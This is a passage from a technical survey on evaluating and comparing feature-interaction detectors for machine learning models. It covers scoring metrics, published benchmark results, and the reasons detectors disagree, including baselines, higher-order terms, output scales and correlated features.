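| Average precision | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

B wins on AUROC and recall, A wins on average precision because its first choice is correct, and R-precision can't separate them.

AUROC is misleading when almost all pairs are false. For example, 30 features form 435 pairs. If the only three true pairs rank 21st, 22nd and 23rd, each ranks above 412 of the 432 false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.95. Yet all of the top 20 pairs are false, and the average precision is only 0.09.

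This also happens in real tests. In 96 benchmark runs, Gao and Sun compared every true pair with every false pair from the same run. Interaction energy ranked the true pair higher in 99.4% of these comparisons, and H-squared reversed 7.5% of the ones that interaction energy ordered correctly. H-squared therefore has a pooled AUROC of about 0.92, but its recall among the top 15 over the whole benchmark was only 0.48.

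R-precision ignores everything below rank R. Tsang, Sun and colleagues tested Mahé, a method that explains single predictions, on four functions with one true interaction each. R was 1, so a detector that ranked the true interaction second scored the same as one that ranked it last. They averaged the scores over 20 inputs in each of ten trials, so the result is the share of inputs for which the detector ranked the true interaction first.

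Recall among the top k depends on how k compares with the number of true pairs. F10 has six true pairs, so with k = 15 a detector can rank nine false pairs above all of them and still get perfect recall. F9 has 15 true pairs, so every false pair in the top 15 takes the place of a true one and lowers recall.

Average precision uses the whole ranking and gives the most weight to the top. Its chance level depends on the share of true pairs. It is 0.45 for three true pairs out of ten, but only 0.02 for three out of 435, so values from tests with different shares are not comparable.

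### Scores that take strength into account

All four metrics weight true pairs equally, so missing the strongest interaction lowers the score no more than missing a negligible one. This is a serious limitation because F1 to F10 have many weak labels. A tester who knows the true strengths can calculate a rank correlation, usually Spearman's, which is 1 if the detector's order matches the true order, around 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if the order is reversed. In a list of ten, swapping the two strongest interactions lowers it to 0.988, but swapping the two weakest lowers it just as much. Moving the strongest interaction to last place lowers it only to 0.45.

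Janizek and colleagues scored detectors by rank correlation on two functions of five independent normal features, in which all ten pairs interact. One function is a sum of products, 10x₁x₂ − 9x₁x₃ + 8x₁x₄ and so on. The other replaces the products with minimums and maximums. They trained networks with two hidden layers and smooth tanh units until the networks explained over 99% of the variance. For the global results, they averaged the magnitudes of each pair's local scores.

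| Detector | Products, global | Products, local | Min/max, global | Min/max, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Hessian at the input | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |
| NID | 0.855 | – | 0.878 | – |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.794 | 0.002 | −0.285 | 0.000 |

The local columns compare each score with the term's true contribution at the same input, which explains some of the low values. The mixed derivative of 10x₁x₂ is 10 everywhere, but the term's value changes in size and sign with the input. The Hessian can therefore have every coefficient right and still have a local correlation near zero.

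The low values for minimums and maximums may also come from the answer key. At (1, 1), the term max(x₁, x₂) equals 1, but its finite difference from a baseline of zeros is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the key contains the term's whole value, including main effects, the output of a detector that correctly removes main effects will not match the key.

Janizek and colleagues also ran a version of remove-and-retrain, a benchmark that other researchers had designed for single features. In the original, a tester removes the features that a method ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much worse it performs, with a faster decline indicating a better method.

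Janizek and colleagues changed the labels by multiplying the chosen interaction term by random noise. Removing both features of the pair would also have removed their main effects, as in group ablation. For example, let the label be 0.5x₁x₂ + 0.3x₁x₃, with independent standard normal features. Noise in the first term adds 0.25 to the lowest possible mean squared error, and noise in the second adds 0.09. If a detector ranks the terms correctly, adding noise in its order raises this error to 0.25 and then 0.34, while the wrong order raises it to 0.09 and then 0.34. Both curves end at the same point, so detectors are compared by how quickly the error rises.

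The test had ten features and 20 interactions with random coefficients. In each of its five versions, all 20 interactions had the same form: the product, the minimum, the maximum, the tanh of the sum, or the cosine of the sum. Janizek and colleagues retrained a network five times after each removal. Integrated Hessians raised the error faster than NID, contextual decomposition and the plain Hessian in all five versions. A sampled version of the Shapley interaction index did equally well but took much more computation.

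NID was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it has a single global ranking, so the same term received noise in every row. A local detector selects a term separately for each row, so it can select the largest one there. Even a perfect global ranking could therefore lose to a good local one.

### Results on formulas with mixed terms

Tsang, Cheng and Liu introduced F1 to F10 in the NID paper and compared detectors on them by AUROC. They trained NID's networks on a third of 30,000 points per function, and tested NID with and without the small separate networks for main effects. They ran NID and Additive Groves, Sorokina and colleagues' tree-based method, ten times each and dropped the best and worst runs. They also tested two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), hierarchical lasso (a penalized regression with product terms), and Friedman and Popescu's interaction statistic.

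| Function | ANOVA | Hierarchical lasso | Friedman and Popescu | Additive Groves | NID, plain | NID, separate main effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| F2 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| F3 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F4 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| F5 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
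| F6 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| F7 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| F8 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| F9 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| F10 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

NID has the highest average score, but most of its lead over Additive Groves comes from F5. Without that function, NID with separate main effects averages 0.91 and Additive Groves 0.90. The two versions of NID have similar averages but differ more on individual functions. Separate main effects improve the score on F2 and F4, where the plain network models main effects as false interactions, but lower it on F6, where the network learns one of the interactions as main effects. Tsang, Cheng and Liu chose NID's formula using these ten functions, so a small lead on them is weak evidence that NID is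 better.

Scoring only pairs also misses one of NID's weaknesses. On the function x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, NID often ranks the pairs perfectly, but when it searches for larger groups, it tends to report a three-way interaction that doesn't exist.

Gao and Sun ran a wider comparison in 2026 on twelve functions: F1 to F10, a benchmark by Friedman and a smooth design. They used 10,000 rows and 32 random seeds for each function. Their own method, LENS, ranks interactions by a score called interaction energy.

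| Detector | Model | Recall among the top 15 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction energy | XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| TreeSHAP | XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| H-squared | XGBoost | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Interaction energy | Smooth network | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | Smooth network | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| NID | Smooth network | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | Not stated | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Archipelago | Not stated | 0.77 | 0.63 |
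| SHAP-IQ | Not stated | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Faith-Shap | Not stated | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| H-squared (*hstats* package) | Not stated | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Iterative random forests | Not stated | 0.44 | 0.22 |

TreeSHAP calculates Shapley interactions from the structure of decision trees, and SHAP-IQ estimates them for any model by sampling. The differences of 0.01 between energy and the detectors with the closest scores are too small to rank them, especially since the table gives no margins of error. The gaps are much larger between energy and H-squared on the same trees, and between Integrated Hessians and NID on the same networks.

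Scores for the other six detectors are harder to compare because Gao and Sun used reference implementations and did not name the models behind the scores. TreeSHAP-IQ needs trees and iterative random forests grow their own, but Archipelago and Faith-Shap can explain any model. The model matters because energy itself scores 0.88 on the trees and 0.95 on the networks. Archipelago scores 0.77 and Integrated Hessians 0.94, but the two may have explained different models, so the gap does not establish that Archipelago is a worse detector.

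The metric also affects which detector scores higher in this table. Archipelago has higher recall than SHAP-IQ but lower average precision, so it finds more true pairs in the top 15 but ranks more false pairs above them.

### Results on logical rules

The functions in the Archipelago paper have 40 features, and three of the four contain AND rules. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu again scored the detectors by AUROC:

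| Function | ArchDetect | Two-way ANOVA | NID | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rules requiring 1 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| One rule requiring −1 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 | – |
| One rule mixing 1 and −1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 | – |

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu say that they built the rules for the contexts that ArchDetect tests. The scores near 0.5 still need an explanation, because the Shapley interaction index should be able to find these interactions. In the rule that requires x₁ through x₂₀ to be 1, a pair has a finite difference of 2 only if the other 18 features are all present. The index gives equal weight to every number of present features, and under that weighting all 18 are present with probability 1/19. The exact index is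 therefore at least 2/19, or 0.105, for every pair in the rule and exactly zero for pairs that don't interact, which would give a perfect AUROC.

Nobody can calculate the exact index for 40 features, because it needs about a trillion model outputs, so the scores of 0.50 describe an estimate from samples. The likely causes of these scores are too few samples or a poor sampling method. A sampler that includes each feature with probability 1/2 will almost never draw the right context, while one that follows the index's weights will draw it about once in 19 tries.

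ANOVA and NID have a different problem because they learn from data. When the data are random 1s and −1s, a rule with 20 conditions applies to about one row in a million. A model trained on such data has almost no chance of learning the rule, and a detector can't find it either.

### Interaction graphs inside tabular networks

Some neural networks for tabular data use a graph or an attention map that assigns a weight to every pair of features, and their developers often present these weights as feature interactions. Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*, tested this claim on data with a known graph. They trained three graph networks (FiGNN, T2G-Former and INCE) and an attention-based one (FT-Transformer) to predict one of ten features from the other nine, and used AUROC to compare the learned weights with the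 true edges.

All four networks scored about 0.5, the level of random guessing, even with 100,000 training rows. BDgraph, a statistical method designed to recover such graphs, scored close to 1 on normally distributed data and did reasonably well on nonlinear data. When Dubbeldam and colleagues removed the false edges from the networks by hand, predictions improved for all but FiGNN, mainly when training data were scarce.

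An "interaction" in this work is a dependence between two features that remains when all the others are known, rather than the usual departure from additivity. In the normally distributed data, the best prediction of any feature is a weighted sum of the others, so a detector of interactions in the usual sense should detect nothing.

The test also scores the networks on edges that training doesn't reward them for learning. Only nine of the 45 possible edges involve the feature to predict. If x₀ affects x₂ only through x₁, a network must use x₁ to predict x₂, but it doesn't have to learn the edge between x₀ and x₁. The result is a good reason not to read attention maps as lists of interactions, but it doesn't show how these networks compare with detectors such as NID or Integrated Hessians.

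### Why the orderings conflict

In each of the four papers that introduced NID, Integrated Hessians, ArchDetect and LENS, the new method comes first or ties for first. NID comes first in its own paper, but it ranks below Integrated Hessians in two others and does no better than chance on AND rules. The Shapley interaction index matches the best detector in one paper and does no better than chance in another.

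This can happen without dishonesty, because people who develop a detector naturally write test functions that contain the kind of interaction they have in mind. They also know how to set up their own method, and may run the others with default settings.

The type of network matters too. Integrated Hessians needs smooth activation functions, and both its own paper and Gao and Sun used them (tanh and softplus, respectively). NID works best with a penalty on large weights, and Tsang, Cheng and Liu tuned that penalty on validation data. Gao and Sun ran NID on the same networks as the other detectors. This is a fair comparison for a user who already has a model, but it is less fair to NID as its developers intended it to be used.

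The choice of baseline also causes disagreement. For standard normal features, a baseline of zeros is also the average input, so it suits methods that need a reference point. Jumelet and Zuidema's formal languages had no such natural baseline, and changing the baseline took Integrated Hessians from perfect to worse than chance on the same network.

The papers also use different metrics. AUROC on 45 pairs, recall among the top 15 and correlation with local contributions can each favour a different detector, even if the model and the function stay the same.

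### Findings that hold across studies

Products of independent features are easy to detect, so success on them alone is weak evidence that a new detector works. Every detector in the Archipelago paper scored at least 0.94 on these products, and three of the five that Janizek and colleagues tested recovered their global order perfectly.

H-squared is a poor way to rank pairs in a fitted model. It fell well behind the leading detectors in tests by Tsang, Cheng and Liu, by Oh, and by Gao and Sun. Gao and Sun got nearly the same low score from two implementations. The tests used different models and metrics, so the weakness is unlikely to come from one setup. H-squared's numerator did very well when used without the division.

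Integrated Hessians ranks above NID in every comparison that ran both on functions Integrated Hessians can handle. The best evidence comes from Gao and Sun, because they developed neither method and tested both on the same networks. This is a good reason to prefer Integrated Hessians when the model is smooth, the user can differentiate it, and a sensible baseline exists.

Results for Shapley-type indices seem to depend on how accurately the tester can calculate them. Janizek and colleagues calculated the Shapley interaction index exactly for five features, and it matched the best detector. TreeSHAP, which doesn't need sampling, reached 0.87 on boosted trees, while the sampling method SHAP-IQ reached 0.72, though possibly on another model. With 40 features and AND rules, the sampled index found nothing. A low score for such an index means little unless the tester reports the number of samples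 and how the sampler chose its contexts.

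## Why detectors disagree about the same model

Two detectors can be applied to the same trained model at the same input, calculate everything correctly, and still rank feature pairs differently. Most of these disagreements come from a few choices built into the methods, and a tester can usually find which choice caused a disagreement with a handful of model calls.

### Disagreement in practice

Geneticists call an interaction between gene variants epistasis, and they have many tools for finding it. Duroux, Melograna and colleagues (2026), in *Turning heterogeneity of statistical epistasis networks to an advantage*, simulated 10,000 people with 1,000 variants each. They planted four interacting pairs and one three-way interaction, which makes seven true pairs. They then ran six tools on these data and kept the 15 highest-ranked pairs from each:

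| Tool | True pairs in the top 15 | Their ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, BOOST and EpiBlaster (each) | The same two planted pairs | 1, 2 |
| MB-MDR, adjusted for main effects | The same two, in reverse order | 1, 2 |
| MB-MDR, not adjusted | Two pairs from the three-way interaction | 2, 3 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | Six of the seven | 7, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15 |

No pair appears on all six lists. LightGBM found the most true pairs, but its six highest-ranked pairs are all false. Both true pairs from the unadjusted MB-MDR contain a variant with a main effect, which is easy to explain because this tool doesn't remove main effects from its scores. The other differences between the lists are harder to interpret because each tool fits its own model, so they may come from the models, the detectors or both.

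Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, avoided this by applying many methods to the same network. The methods score single features, not pairs. On COMPAS, a dataset about US criminal defendants, they often ranked the features differently. To find out why, Koenen and Wright simulated data from known formulas. In one formula, a feature with a mean of 2 adds its own value to the output. Its score averages 2 when the baseline is zero and 0 when the baseline is the mean. Plain gradients score it about 1 everywhere, because that is its slope.

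Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement. But their simulations had no interactions or correlated features, so this conclusion may not hold for interaction detectors, which can differ in more ways.

Several conflicting scores can all be correct. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, proved that fourteen attribution methods all add up the same individual and interaction effects, but with different weights. In their example, a model scores how much a picture looks like a study room:

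3 · book + 2 · desk · lamp · book

If all three objects are present, the output is 5. The Shapley value gives the book its own 3 plus a third of the interaction's 2, or 3.67. Removing the book lowers the output by 5. Both numbers describe the model accurately, but the Shapley value splits the interaction among the three objects, while removal counts all of it toward the book.

### Higher-order terms

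Interaction detectors face the same problem when a pair belongs to a larger interaction. Take the function x₁x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. The finite difference for x₁ and x₂ is 0 if x₃ is absent and 1 if it is present, so a pair score depends on how much weight each case gets. The table also shows what happens after adding a separate term, 0.4x₄x₅, with both of its features equal to 1:

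| Method | Calculation for (x₁, x₂) | Score of (x₁, x₂) | Score of (x₄, x₅) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | x₃ always absent | 0 | 0.4 |
| Integrated Hessians, per cell | ∫∫ αβ · αβ dα dβ = ⅓ × ⅓ | 1/9 = 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Shapley-Taylor | ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.4 |
| Shapley interaction index | ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Faith-Shap | ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mixed derivative at the input | x₃ = 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

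The Möbius coefficient of a pair is its finite difference with every other feature absent. It is zero here because the whole product belongs to the group of three. The weights for the three Shapley-type indices follow from the earlier formulas for three features, and they do not change when x₄ and x₅ are added to the function.

For Integrated Hessians, the mixed derivative of x₁x₂x₃ with respect to x₁ and x₂ is x₃, which equals αβ at position αβ on the path. The method multiplies this by another αβ, and integrating α²β² over α and β from 0 to 1 gives ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9. Each of the nine cells, including the three self terms, receives 1/9 of the product x₁x₂x₃.

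The Möbius coefficient and Shapley-Taylor rank (x₄, x₅) first, and the other four methods rank (x₁, x₂) first. Both pairs interact, so a test that only separates interacting pairs from non-interacting ones would not detect this disagreement. A rank correlation with the true strengths would detect it, but its value would depend on which method the tester used to define those strengths.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods by how much higher-order terms affect them. It calls an effect pure if it is measured with all other features absent, full if it is measured with all of them present, and partial if it lies in between. In the product x₁x₂x₃, the pure interaction of x₁ and x₂ is 0 and the full interaction is 1.

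Even the sign of an interaction can depend on the weights. Tsai and colleagues give an example with 11 people who can work on a task. One person alone produces nothing. A larger group produces 1 unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair of people in it, because pairs sometimes fail to cooperate. The table shows the finite difference for two of these people and the weight that each index gives it:

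| Other people present | Finite difference | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 10% | 18% | 5% |
| One | −1.1 | 10% | 16% | 8% |
| Two to nine | −0.1 | 80% | 65% | 87% |
| **Score** | | **0** | **0.10** | **−0.09** |

The 1.9 arises because the task needs at least two people, so one person alone produces nothing and a pair produces 1.9 units. Tsai and colleagues argue that the score should be close to −0.1, the effect in most groups, and their own index, Faith-Shap, comes closest. Someone who wants to know what happens when two people join an empty group would care more about the 1.9. All three scores are exact, so more computation would not make them agree.

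A tester can check for this cause by calculating the pair's finite difference twice, once with the other features at their input values and once with them at the baseline. If the results differ, the pair's interaction depends on other features, and methods that weight contexts differently will disagree about it. If the results match, higher-order terms are a less likely cause, but the check can miss a logical rule that requires some features to be present and others absent.

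### Slopes and large changes

The function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is a single ReLU unit. Its output is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 if either is 0, so its finite difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. But its mixed derivative, like that of any ReLU network, is zero away from the bend, which here is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. A program that calculates second derivatives of a ReLU network will therefore return zero for every pair, even if it averages them along a path.

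The solution from Janizek and colleagues is to replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, whose setting s controls how closely it follows the original. Here are the scores for this unit at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros:

| Activation | Finite difference | Mixed derivative at the input | Integrated Hessians, per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 as computed |
| SoftPlus, s = 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
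| SoftPlus, s = 10 | 0.86 | 0.0005 | 0.17 |
| SoftPlus, s = 100 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.17 |

With s = 1, the derivative at the input detects the interaction, but only because smoothing has changed the function so much that its finite difference fell from 1 to 0.24. With s = 10, the function is close to the original and the derivative has almost vanished. SoftPlus therefore doesn't fix a detector that uses only derivatives at the input. Integrated Hessians follows a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that crosses the bend, so with SoftPlus it does detect the interaction, and its score settles at 0.17 as s grows.

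The XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of two features is 1, has a finite difference of 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 at (1, 1). In the smooth but saturated XOR network described earlier, the mixed derivative is 0 at all four inputs. But the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ has the same four outputs and a mixed derivative of −2 everywhere. So the derivative depends on the model's outputs at points near the input, even if the features only take the values 0 and 1.

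The derivative is still the right measure of what a slight change would do. In Koenen and Wright's tests, plain gradients were poor measures of how much a feature contributed to a prediction, but they separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly when effects were linear.

To check for this cause, a tester can shrink the change to the features and recompute the finite difference. For the ReLU unit at (1, 1), lowering both features by 1 gives a finite difference of 1. Lowering them by 0.75 gives 0.5, and lowering them by 0.5 or less gives 0. Some decrease is normal, because even for a plain product the finite difference shrinks with the square of the change. If it drops to exactly zero, the interaction lies some distance from the input, where a local derivative can't detect it.

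### The baseline

For a product of two features, changing the baseline can remove the interaction or reverse its sign. Fumagalli and colleagues give the general formula for a term βx₁x₂ with baseline values b₁ and b₂:

interaction = β(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂)

For the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), this gives:

| Baseline | f(both) − f(x₁ only) − f(x₂ only) + f(neither) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
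| (0, 0) | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 − 0 − 2 + 0 | −1 |

With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ has the same value whether it is present or absent, so removing it changes nothing. In general, a feature that equals its baseline gets an interaction of zero with every other feature. This often happens with images and tables, where a black pixel or a zero in a column can be informative.

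The choice of baseline affects scores for pairs more than scores for single features. In an additive model, changing the baseline adds a constant to each feature's score, so the old and new scores are perfectly correlated across inputs. This explains why Koenen and Wright found high correlations between methods that assigned very different values. For the product x₁x₂, changing the baseline also adds terms in x₁ and x₂ to the pair's score. If the features are independent and standard normal, the scores from the baseline (0, 0) are x₁x₂ and those from (1, 1) are (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1). Their correlation across inputs is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

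Two testers who both set the baseline to zero can also be using different baselines without noticing, because zero is the average input if the features are standardized but the smallest value if they run from 0 to 1. Koenen and Wright tested several common ways of scaling features and found that methods with a fixed baseline of zero became less accurate when zero was not the average, especially for nonlinear effects.

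A tester can run both detectors again with the same baseline. If the scores then converge, the baseline caused the disagreement. Jumelet and Zuidema make this check easier by treating a detector as two separate parts, a rule for removing features and a formula for measuring the effect, so a tester can change one part at a time. Listing each feature's distance from its baseline also helps, because a distance near zero explains why all of that feature's interactions are small.

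### Normalisation

H-squared reports the share of a pair's joint effect that comes from interaction, whereas interaction energy reports the amount. Gao and Sun show how far apart the two can be with a simple model of four independent features that are each −1 or 1. Its formula is 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + εx₃x₄, where ε is a small number and the last term is an error from training. With ε = 0.001, the scores are:

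| Pair | Main-effect energy | Interaction energy | H-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| (x₃, x₄) | 0 | 0.000001 | 1 |

H-squared gives the training error the highest possible score because x₃ and x₄ affect the model's output only through their interaction. More data wouldn't help, because as ε shrinks, the interaction energy of (x₃, x₄) approaches zero but the pair's H-squared stays at 1 until the term disappears completely.

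Gao and Sun also derive the condition for this reversal. Let M be the energy of a pair's main effects and Δ its interaction energy. H-squared equals 1/(1 + M/Δ), so it ranks the pair with the smaller interaction first whenever that pair has the smaller M/Δ. Pairs of irrelevant features in a fitted model often meet this condition. Their main effects are larger than their interactions, but pairs that truly interact often have an even higher M/Δ because their features have large main effects.

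For this reason, H-squared reversed 7.5% of the benchmark comparisons that interaction energy had ordered correctly, about 26,000. In the reversed comparisons, the median M/Δ was 736 for the true pairs and 103 for the false pairs. In H-squared's top 15, 88% of the false pairs consisted of two irrelevant features.

In one run with 435 pairs, for example, the ten true pairs had the ten largest interaction energies, but only five of them ranked in the top 15 by H-squared. The other ten were pairs of irrelevant features, whose interaction energies were at least ten thousand times smaller than that of the weakest true pair.

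The remedy is to print the numerator and denominator next to every H-squared value. A high ratio is informative when both numbers are large, because the pair then has a substantial effect and most of it is interaction, but readers can learn little about the model from it when both are tiny.

### The output scale

Suppose a classifier's logit is −3 with neither of two features present, −1 with either one alone, and 1 with both. Each feature adds 2, so the finite difference is 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.047, 0.269, 0.269 and 0.731, and their finite difference is 0.731 − 0.269 − 0.269 + 0.047 = 0.24. A detector applied to the logits therefore reports no interaction, while one applied to the probabilities reports a considerable one.

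The sign on the probability scale also depends on where the logits start. Here each feature still adds 2 to the logit, and only the starting point changes:

| Logit with neither feature | Probabilities (neither, one, both) | Finite difference of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 | +0.24 |
| −2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | −0.28 |

The curve that converts logits into probabilities is steepest in the middle and flat at both ends. A feature therefore has a larger effect on the probability if another feature has already moved the prediction into the steep part, and a smaller effect if the other feature has moved it into a flat part. Because the remaining features determine the starting point, the same two features can appear to help each other in one prediction and substitute for each other in another.

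Count models behave similarly. In an insurance model that is additive on the logarithmic scale, one feature might double a claim rate of 0.1 and another triple it. The rate is then 0.1 with neither feature, 0.2 or 0.3 with one, and 0.6 with both, so the finite difference is 0.2. Gao and Sun measure interactions in their insurance model on the logarithmic scale, where this pair would score zero.

Published methods differ in which output they explain. Koenen and Wright note that most attribution methods for networks use the values before the final conversion to probabilities, while Oh explains the probability of the class that the model predicts for each input. When there are two classes, their probabilities sum to 1, so the interaction for one class is the negative of the interaction for the other. With Oh's approach, a pair's score can therefore change sign between two inputs just because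 the model predicts different classes for them.

If a detector scores the pair on both scales and finds an interaction on only one, the interaction comes from the conversion between them. Some interactions, such as XOR, remain under any conversion that preserves the order of the outputs. In XOR, turning x₁ on raises the output if x₂ is off and lowers it if x₂ is on, and any such conversion preserves this reversal.

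### Correlated inputs

Correlated features distort a detector's results in one of two ways, depending on how it replaces feature values. Replacing a feature without regard to the others produces inputs that never occur, while using replacements that fit the other features mixes the features' effects.

An example shows the size of the first distortion. Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9 and the input is (1.5, 1.5). When x₁ is 1.5, x₂ averages 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.44. Replacing x₂ with its overall mean of 0 puts it 3.1 of those standard deviations below 1.35, and replacing it with −1.5, an ordinary value in another row, puts it 6.5 below. Training did not determine what the model does at such points, so the finite difference partly measures extrapolation.

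For the second distortion, let the model be x₁ + x₂, with a correlation of 0.6 and the input (1, 1). If only x₁ is present, a conditional method fills in the value of x₂ to expect when x₁ is 1, which is 0.6. The average outputs are:

- both present: 2
- only x₁ present: 1 + 0.6 = 1.6
- only x₂ present: 0.6 + 1 = 1.6
- neither present: 0

The finite difference is 2 − 1.6 − 1.6 + 0 = −1.2, although the model is the plain sum x₁ + x₂. The score is negative because the two features carry overlapping information, so learning the second after the first adds less to the prediction than learning it alone would. This overlap is a property of the data, not the model. Fumagalli and colleagues derive this result for any linear function of two correlated normal features. They also prove that the two kinds of replacement give the same result when features are independent.

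*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* addresses the same problem in scores for single features. Common measures of a feature's contribution to prediction combine the effects of interactions and dependencies, so the paper splits each score into a standalone part, a part due to interactions and a part due to dependencies.

Even detectors that ignore correlation when replacing features can disagree. For the function x₁x₂ at the input (0, 0), the output is zero unless both features are absent. Oh's method takes both replacement values from the same row of the data, so the average output with both absent is the average of x₁x₂. When the correlation is 0.6, this average is 0.6, and so is the interaction. Drawing the two values from different rows gives an average of 0 and therefore no interaction.

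A detector can avoid reporting false pairs even when features are correlated. In tests by Heiß and colleagues, their detector correctly rejected an irrelevant feature that was strongly correlated with the feature under study. It builds on accumulated local effects, a technique that moves a feature only a short distance from each real row, so it stays close to the data and does not credit one feature with another's effect. The detector's false positive rate rose slightly when they added higher-order terms.

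As a control, the tester can train an additive model, which can't contain interactions, on the same data and run every detector on it with the same settings. The correct score for every pair is zero, so a detector that reports any pairs is responding to correlations, the output scale or its own sampling noise. To test whether extrapolation causes the disagreement, the tester can measure how far each perturbed input lies from the nearest real row and check whether the detectors still disagree when they use only the closest inputs.

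### Sorting a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct, because methods define contribution differently. That is true of many examples above, but not of all disagreements. A method can also estimate the quantity it defines inaccurately, or rely on an assumption that the model violates. In those cases one of the results is wrong, or at least useless for its purpose.

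The following procedure separates the three possibilities for a pair on which two detectors disagree:

1. Confirm that both detectors use the same trained model, the same input and the same output. Retraining can change the interactions themselves. For a classifier, compare both detectors on the logit scale and for the same class.
2. Put the scores in comparable units. Check whether a score is squared, divided by the distance from the baseline, or split between two cells, and remove any division by the size of the joint effect.
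3. Use the same baseline and the same rule for replacing features. If a method can't use the other's rule, calculate what its formula would give for a simple product with each baseline.
4. Run any method that uses sampling again with different random seeds, then with many more samples.
5. Calculate the pair's finite difference directly, with the other features at their input values and then at the baseline. This takes eight model calls.
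6. Run both detectors on the additive control, and on a function with one planted product. Use the same kind of network and the same settings as for the disputed model.

If the disagreement disappears in one of the first three steps, the detectors were measuring different quantities, and the user should pick the one that fits the decision. For example, someone who wants to know why an applicant's risk is above average needs an average baseline, and a tester who wants feature pairs for an additive pricing formula needs to measure interactions on the scale where the formula's terms are added.

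Step 4 checks for estimation error. For the function x₁x₂x₃ + 0.4x₄x₅ at an input of ones, the exact Shapley interaction index is 0.5 for (x₁, x₂) and 0.4 for (x₄, x₅). An estimate from 20 random contexts gives exactly 0.4 for (x₄, x₅), because its finite difference is the same in every context. For (x₁, x₂), each context gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the average falls below 0.4 in 13% of runs, which reverses the ranking of the two pairs. With 400 contexts, this happens in fewer than one run in ten thousand. A reversal that appears with only some random seeds is therefore not evidence that two methods measure different things.

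Step 5 shows whether the pair depends on higher-order terms, in which case the detectors again answer different questions. It also shows when a method's assumptions have failed. If the finite difference is large in both contexts and a gradient method reports zero, the network is probably piecewise linear or has levelled off near the input. Step 6 detects such failures too, and they are often easy to recognise once the tester knows what each method assumes:

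| Detector | Assumption that can fail | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed derivative | The model curves near the input | Zero for all or almost all pairs |
| Integrated Hessians | Second derivatives exist along the path | Zero for all pairs, or scores that change with the SoftPlus setting |
| ArchDetect | Two contexts reveal every interaction | Zero for a pair that interacts in a mixed context |
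| NID | Interacting features meet in the first hidden layer | Zero or a low score, but a large finite difference |
| Finite differences with unconditional replacement | The model behaves sensibly on unusual inputs | The score shrinks when replacements stay close to real rows |
| Conditional methods | Overlapping information counts as interaction | Nonzero scores on the additive control |

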